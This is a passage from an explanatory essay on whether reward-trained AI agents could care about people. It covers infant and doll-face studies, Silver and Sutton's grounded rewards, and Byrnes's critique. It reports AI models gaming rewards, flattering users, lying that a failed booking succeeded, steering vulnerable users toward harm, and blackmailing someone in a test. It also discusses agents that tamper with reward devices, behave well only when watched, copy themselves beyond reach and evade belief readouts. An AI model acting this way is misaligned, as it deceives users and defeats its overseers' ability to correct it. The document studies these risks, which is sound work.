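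Younger children also seem to notice whether someone is responding to them. In an experiment described by Gaudreau and colleagues, children of 12 to 25 months either talked with a researcher over video chat or watched recordings of her, in six sessions. Those who had chatted with her were more likely to prefer her to a stranger afterwards. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes nine-month-olds who changed their babbling to resemble their mothers' speech when the mothers' replies followed the babbling, but not when the replies came at unrelated times.

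Experience with recordings can have the opposite effect. In experiments that Troseth and colleagues cite, infants who first saw an unresponsive person on video later reacted less to someone trying to interact with them over a live link. The infants appear to have learned that people on screens don't respond, so they partly ignored a real one. An AI trained mostly on recordings could learn something similar.

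Contingent interaction therefore seems to help children tell people from recordings of people, but it builds on a preference for faces that they have from birth. The people on these video links were real. Children might have taken a simulated figure for a person too if it responded at the right moments, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Adults, dolls and a virtual victim

Adults know that a doll is not a person, but their brains seem to take a moment to register it. In 2011 Thalia Wheatley and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they looked at pictures of human faces, doll faces and clocks. Between 175 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared, both human and doll faces produced a stronger response than clocks. After about 400 milliseconds, only human faces still produced a stronger response. The early response seems to depend on the form of a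 face, and the later one on something that human faces have and doll faces lack. People correct their response to illusory faces similarly, but faster.

In a 2013 brain-scanning study, Wheatley, Christine Looser and Swaroop Guntupalli compared responses to the faces of people and mannequins, and of real dogs and toy dogs. In an early face-processing region, the patterns of activity depended only on whether a face was human or canine. In later regions, they also depended on whether the face was alive. Nobody seems to have looked for this kind of internal signal in AI models. But every face in both studies was a picture, so the results show that people's brains distinguish a picture of a person from a picture of a doll, and they would presumably class a photograph of someone who died a century ago as alive.

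Knowing that a figure is unreal doesn't stop people from reacting to it, either. In 2006 Mel Slater and colleagues ran a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a virtual woman as the victim. They told 34 volunteers to give her a memory test and an electric shock for each wrong answer, with the voltage rising each time. She complained more and more and eventually demanded to stop. All the volunteers knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. The 23 who saw and heard her still showed clear signs of stress, including in skin and heart measurements, and six of them stopped before the last shock. The other 11 communicated with her only by text, and all of them carried on to the end.

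So the extra traces caused the difference here, even though no person produced them. The woman protested in response to the volunteers' own actions, which probably made her more convincing, so contingency can also strengthen a response to a likeness. It is less clear that the volunteers were concerned for her. Marcus Cheetham and colleagues later showed scenes from the experiment to people in a brain scanner. The viewers' responses to the woman's pain were related to how prone they were to feel distressed themselves, not to how much concern they usually felt for others. A person who only wants their own distress to end can look away instead of helping the victim.

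Milgram's original volunteers were supposed to believe that the victim was a real man in pain, and in the best-known version of the experiment 26 of 40 still gave the highest shock. However, some volunteers had doubts. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reported from Milgram's unpublished laboratory records that, in 18 of 23 versions, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave milder ones on average than people who didn't. Some of those who went furthest may only have claimed afterwards that they never believed it. But if we take the answers at face value, believing that the victim was real made people gentler, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle more often when it said that he was real.

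## Rewards taken from what happens to users

The toads learned to refuse bumblebees by being stung. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI systems should also learn mainly from the consequences of what they do. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes training a fitness assistant on its user's heart rate and a language tutor on its pupil's exam results. Unlike a label drawn from a picture, these signals change when the person's condition changes. If training on consequences can make an AI care about people, it should work for agents like these.

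Most language models learn partly from people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton compare this to an expert judging a cake from its recipe, and would prefer feedback from someone who has eaten the cake. They are mainly concerned with performance, because a model that learns from raters can't discover a good strategy that the raters undervalue. They call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the agent's environment. People are part of that environment, so a user's report of a headache counts, as do sales figures and carbon dioxide levels. The agents they propose would learn continuously for months or years, so a health assistant would have time to find out whether its advice worked.

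Both men now run companies based on this idea. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly with about a billion dollars. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Sutton's new company, Oak Lab.

### How feedback would choose the signals

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose learning at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to raise a reward computed from measurements. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts how the system computes that reward. They describe the reward function only as a neural network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and produces a number. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher whose theory of sympathy came up earlier, pictures a simpler version with 100 measurements:

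R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

Each s is a measurement, such as hours of sleep, and each w is that measurement's current weight. For a user who wants to get fitter, the scheme might work like this.

1. The user types "improve my fitness", and the system gives weight to heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
2. The agent tries out suggestions and learns which ones raise R.
3. After a month of long walks, the user complains of exhaustion.
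4. The system lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep, and the agent adapts.

A few complaints could therefore steer a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton also see this as a safety benefit, because an agent could notice that it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour, and people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much damage. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

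### The step counter on the paint shaker

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the plan would produce agents that are indifferent to whether people live or die. He looks for specification gaming, scoring well in a way the designers did not want. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker, or leave it on the user's wrist and threaten to kill them unless they exercise.

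These two examples fail in different ways, and the table gives similar examples for other signals. The paint shaker, the bribe and most of the right-hand column come from Byrnes, and the remaining entries follow the same pattern.

| Signal | Cheating the instrument | Coercing or altering the user |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | Attach the tracker to a paint shaker | Force the user to exercise |
| Hours of sleep | Put the tracker on a heavier sleeper | Drug the user |
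| Spanish exam | Bribe the examiner | Lock the user in with a tutor |
| User's feedback | Send the approval itself | Threaten the user until they approve |
| Signs of distress | Disconnect the microphone | Change the user so that they never show distress |

Only the middle column describes a proxy problem. An agent that puts the tracker in a paint shaker would score just as well if the user died. Better measurement helps with this problem. For instance, a tracker could compare the wearer's pulse with their movements, and an exam board could send a second examiner.

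The cases in the right-hand column would still occur with perfect instruments, because the user really did walk 20,000 steps or sleep for ten hours. The reward depended on the right person but ignored whether they agreed to any of it, much as Hibbard's life-satisfaction measure did. Penalizing distress would discourage threats, but it would also give the agent a reason to make people placid.

Byrnes makes this argument about an agent that gets nearly all its behaviour from rewards. Such an agent would learn what people want the way a hunter learns what a deer wants, as a fact to use in its plans. Byrnes doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. He thinks they pick up much of their behaviour from human text, and that a model's apparent niceness is therefore some evidence of how it will act.

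### Whether users could correct the agent in time

The two-level scheme is meant to catch such failures, since a user whom the agent forces to exercise will presumably complain. Byrnes answers that changing the weights is useless if every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He supports this with examples but doesn't prove it, so some combination of measurements might be very hard to cheat. However, an agent that understood the scheme and controlled the user's feedback could influence which measurements counted, so it wouldn't have to cheat on all of them.

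Silver addressed a version of this worry on a Google DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver suggested that an AI with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would recognise people's distress as the paperclips piled up and switch to a different mix of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

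His suggestion is reasonable for harm that builds up slowly and that the agent doesn't try to hide. When developers see a system misbehave, they can already switch it off, change the reward and try again. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles because hitting targets earned more points than finishing the race. Byrnes expects this process to keep working, and to make money, until agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An agent at that stage might behave well while people were watching and copy itself somewhere they couldn't reach. So the disagreement is largely about whether researchers will find a reward that needs no further correction before agents learn to avoid being corrected.

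Sutton seems less interested than Silver in building human welfare into the reward. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview from September 2025, he called the reward function arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. He also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That principle would rule out everything in the right-hand column of the table, but heart monitors and exams don't measure whether a change was voluntary, so the reward would need another way to include it.

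One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued more hopefully that developers will have to solve specification gaming before such agents can become very capable. AlphaZero, Silver's later game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in games whose rules leave almost no room for cheating, but research is easier to game. If a company rewarded a million AI agents for writing papers that looked good, it might get a million impressive papers with methods that failed. Progress would stall until the company found a reward that the agents couldn't game, and that discovery might also help make AI safe.

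Byrnes replied that a company could make do with a button that delivers the agent's reward. The company would tell the agent to earn a billion dollars, and press the button only after the money was in the bank and the lawyers had checked it. He compared this to controlling an addict by being the only supplier of the drug, and said it would work until the agent could seize the button. He also thought it would fail for research on AI safety, where people often can't tell a correct argument from a persuasive one. The commenter was more confident that people can check such work.

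Much of the commenter's argument doesn't apply to the button, because the button lets a company profit from an agent without solving the general problem. It also shows that market pressure protects the company more than its customers, since a company soon notices if its agent fails to make money but may never hear about a customer the agent harmed while making it.

### What models learn from users' approval

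User feedback is at the top of the two-level scheme, and developers have already trained language models on it. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

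OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

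Silver could fairly point out that people noticed the harm and corrected it within days, and that user feedback helped persuade OpenAI to act. But employees made the correction after deciding that they had misread the earlier ratings. A system that automatically adjusted its rewards to please users might have become even more sycophantic. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

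*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on "Love Reactions", which users click when they particularly like a reply. These clicks were correlated with users returning over the long term, and a model predicted them accurately across ten updates of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate). The researchers still advise combining the prediction with checks on facts and safety, because the prediction alone mostly rewards a positive tone.

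A defender of grounded rewards could object that a thumbs-up isn't one, because the user clicks it moments after reading the advice and before acting on it. The click is closer to a judgment of the advice than to a measure of its results. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ratings collected later might have been better.

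In one experiment from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on the approval of simulated users played by other language models. Each user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided, and then rated the rest of the conversation. Users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Users gave their ratings after the pleasant consequences of their choice but before any harmful ones. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic because they arranged for the harmful choice to feel good, although a real first cigarette can also be enjoyable, and lung cancer takes decades to develop.

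In another experiment, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is another case of gaming the measure of satisfaction, since users' satisfaction no longer depended on whether they had a ticket.

In one experiment, users asked a chatbot therapist to support plans such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they depended on the chatbot and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If ordinary users always approve of honest advice and gameable users never do, an honest model scores 98% and one that encourages only the gameable users scores 100%. The harm would barely show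 in an average over all users, but the whole difference in score comes from these rare cases and favours the wrong behaviour, as with the mannequins and hidden people in the street example.

The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Efforts to fix them had mixed results:

- Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the scores on the standard tests.
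- They had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model started talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. The text does show that a model can write fluently about a person's welfare while working against it.

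No real people took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the results show how a model will treat vulnerable users but not how many such users there are. The models were also small, though the largest, with 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

Later studies have involved real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human judges did, even when the users mentioned deceiving someone. People who had talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on those ratings, their models will become more sycophantic. But the problem seems treatable. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested models for one harmful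 kind of sycophancy in everyday advice and found rates from 5% to 56%, with lower rates in more capable models.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that developers should train for people's long-term welfare rather than their immediate approval. That requires measuring the two separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) does this on a small scale by recording both what people think of a model's feedback on their writing and whether the writing improves. Writing quality is easier to measure than long-term welfare, but a comparison like this could reveal when a model had learned to please people without helping them.

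### Whether the reward comes from the world or the meter

Better measurement may not be enough for a very capable agent. In a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that what such an agent is rewarded for would be ambiguous to it, and that no observation could resolve the ambiguity in our favour. In their example, a box displays a number for how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent could infer that it is rewarded for improving the world, or for whatever number the camera reads.

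The same argument applies to the step counter.

1. As long as the user wears the tracker normally, "my reward is the user's steps" and "my reward is the tracker's count" predict exactly the same rewards.
2. The agent's experience therefore can't favour either explanation. By Bayes' rule,

   P(steps | data) / P(count | data) = P(steps) / P(count) × 1

   so the agent's final odds are the odds it started with.
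3. A test is cheap. The agent can have someone shake the tracker while the user sits still.
4. The reward goes up. This refutes the first explanation, and the agent now knows that controlling the tracker is enough.

Cohen and his colleagues think the agent would then try to secure the device against anybody who might repair it or switch it off. Each extra precaution would make its future rewards slightly more certain, so it would always have a use for more energy and materials, which people need to survive.

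The objection to picture labels was that the score didn't depend on the person at all. A heart-rate reward does, but only through a chain of devices, and the agent can intervene at any link. This is a more serious problem for grounded rewards than any particular faulty instrument. Adding a second instrument may stop a weak agent, but not one that can control both.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions stated in the paper. One is that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended. The common-cause argument suggests that it might, because a healthy user is a simple explanation of many readings at once. But such a bias would only delay the conclusion, since a single successful test would overturn it. Another assumption is that the agent plans far ahead to collect reward. Byrnes notes that an agent rewarded only for the next hour would have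 less reason to seize power, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

A different reply is that the agent would not come to want the reward itself. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued this in the same year, and Yudkowsky's critics made a similar reply about training on ratings. Byrnes takes a similar view in his exchanges with commenters. He imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button, which sends a signal down a wire behind the wall. The agent will probably come to want people to press the button. Even if it knows all about the wire, it may have no wish to cut it open and trigger the signal directly, because it judges plans by what it values now. Many people likewise understand how an addictive drug would affect them and choose never to try it.

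One commenter thought this was too delicate, because a dim agent would be content with a video of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a slightly cleverer one still would go for the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon give up on videos, because no reward follows them. That is a good answer about videos, but as Byrnes acknowledges, the same learning is a problem with the wire. If the agent ever tried the wire, a reward would follow, so it would learn that the wire is as good as the button and get hooked.

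The two sides therefore agree about an agent that has already tried the shortcut, but disagree about whether an agent would try it. In practice, an agent might find the shortcut by accident. Step trackers sometimes count the jolts of a bumpy road as steps, so a fitness agent could get a reward every time its user took the bus. It might then start recommending bus rides without reasoning about where its reward came from. Hibbard's idea of defining goals in terms of a learned model of the world would avoid this if the designers could identify which part of the model represents the person, because the agent would then earn nothing for a jolt it recognised as a jolt.

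### Rewarding what an agent believes about people

People's concern for one another appears to work somewhat like that. Someone who learns that a friend has recovered from an illness feels glad immediately, before seeing the friend. Forging the friend's medical report wouldn't bring the same relief, because the forger would know the friend was still ill. Byrnes thinks that part of the human brain's reward system responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens to them, and that a safe agent may need something similar.

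In essays on the neuroscience of social instincts, Byrnes has sketched how this might develop without anybody programming in the concept of a friend.

1. Inborn circuits respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face or a voice, much like the templates of newborn chicks and infants.
2. These circuits act as a teacher. Whenever they fire, another part of the brain learns to connect the signal with whatever the person has in mind at the time.
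3. The learned signal generalises to people who aren't there. It becomes active when someone reads a letter from a friend, although no face or voice is present.
4. Other circuits estimate how the friend feels. If the person likes the friend, the thought that the friend is in pain is unpleasant and the thought that the friend is happy is rewarding.

The crude detector therefore only has to start the process. A child could first respond to any face and later care about a pen friend she has never seen. A machine would need to generalise in a similar way to protect the person hidden behind the van.

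It would also make the paint shaker much less appealing. An agent whose reward depended on believing that its user was healthy would gain nothing by shaking the tracker, because it would know that the shaker had produced the steps. In a thought experiment from the comments, a person must press one of two buttons. One makes a rabbit disappear painlessly, the other makes it disappear in agony, and both then erase the person's memory of it. Most people would surely choose the first, although they would feel the same afterwards whichever they pressed. An agent that cared only about its future readings would have no reason to prefer either button.

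Byrnes expects such a system to make mistakes in both directions. Because it starts from crude signs, it can attach concern to teddy bears, imaginary friends and film characters, and an agent might spend its time on these instead of people. This misplaced concern is tolerable as long as the agent still has time and resources for everybody else.

The opposite mistake, failing to recognise a real person, is worse. Someone who finds another person's suffering unpleasant can avoid the feeling without helping, by looking away or by no longer thinking of the sufferer as a fellow human being. Byrnes mentions compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them has become too hard, and his other essays treat dehumanisation as a side effect of the same reward. An agent with this kind of sympathy could become worse at recognising people when they most needed help. Better sensors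 wouldn't help, because the agent would have a motive to misinterpret what they detected. The models that Williams and colleagues trained produced convenient reasons for what their rewards favoured, even though none of those rewards depended on the models' beliefs.

A machine version would also need a way to read the agent's beliefs, perhaps from features like those Anthropic found for eyes and mouths. Training on such a readout could make it unreliable. One commenter on Byrnes's essay worried that an AI would learn to think in forms the readout didn't detect, and so avoid being punished for those thoughts.

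Byrnes presents these ideas as unfinished. He says that nobody yet understands how the human reward system produces compassion, and that nobody has proposed a reward function that gives strong reason to expect a powerful agent of this kind to spare its makers and users if it could kill them. He still guesses that a solution exists, because some clever and ambitious people are also kind. Engineers might improve on the human version by weakening the drive for status and strengthening compassion. But they would be adjusting an unfamiliar kind of mind, without the long experience people have of how human sympathy fails.
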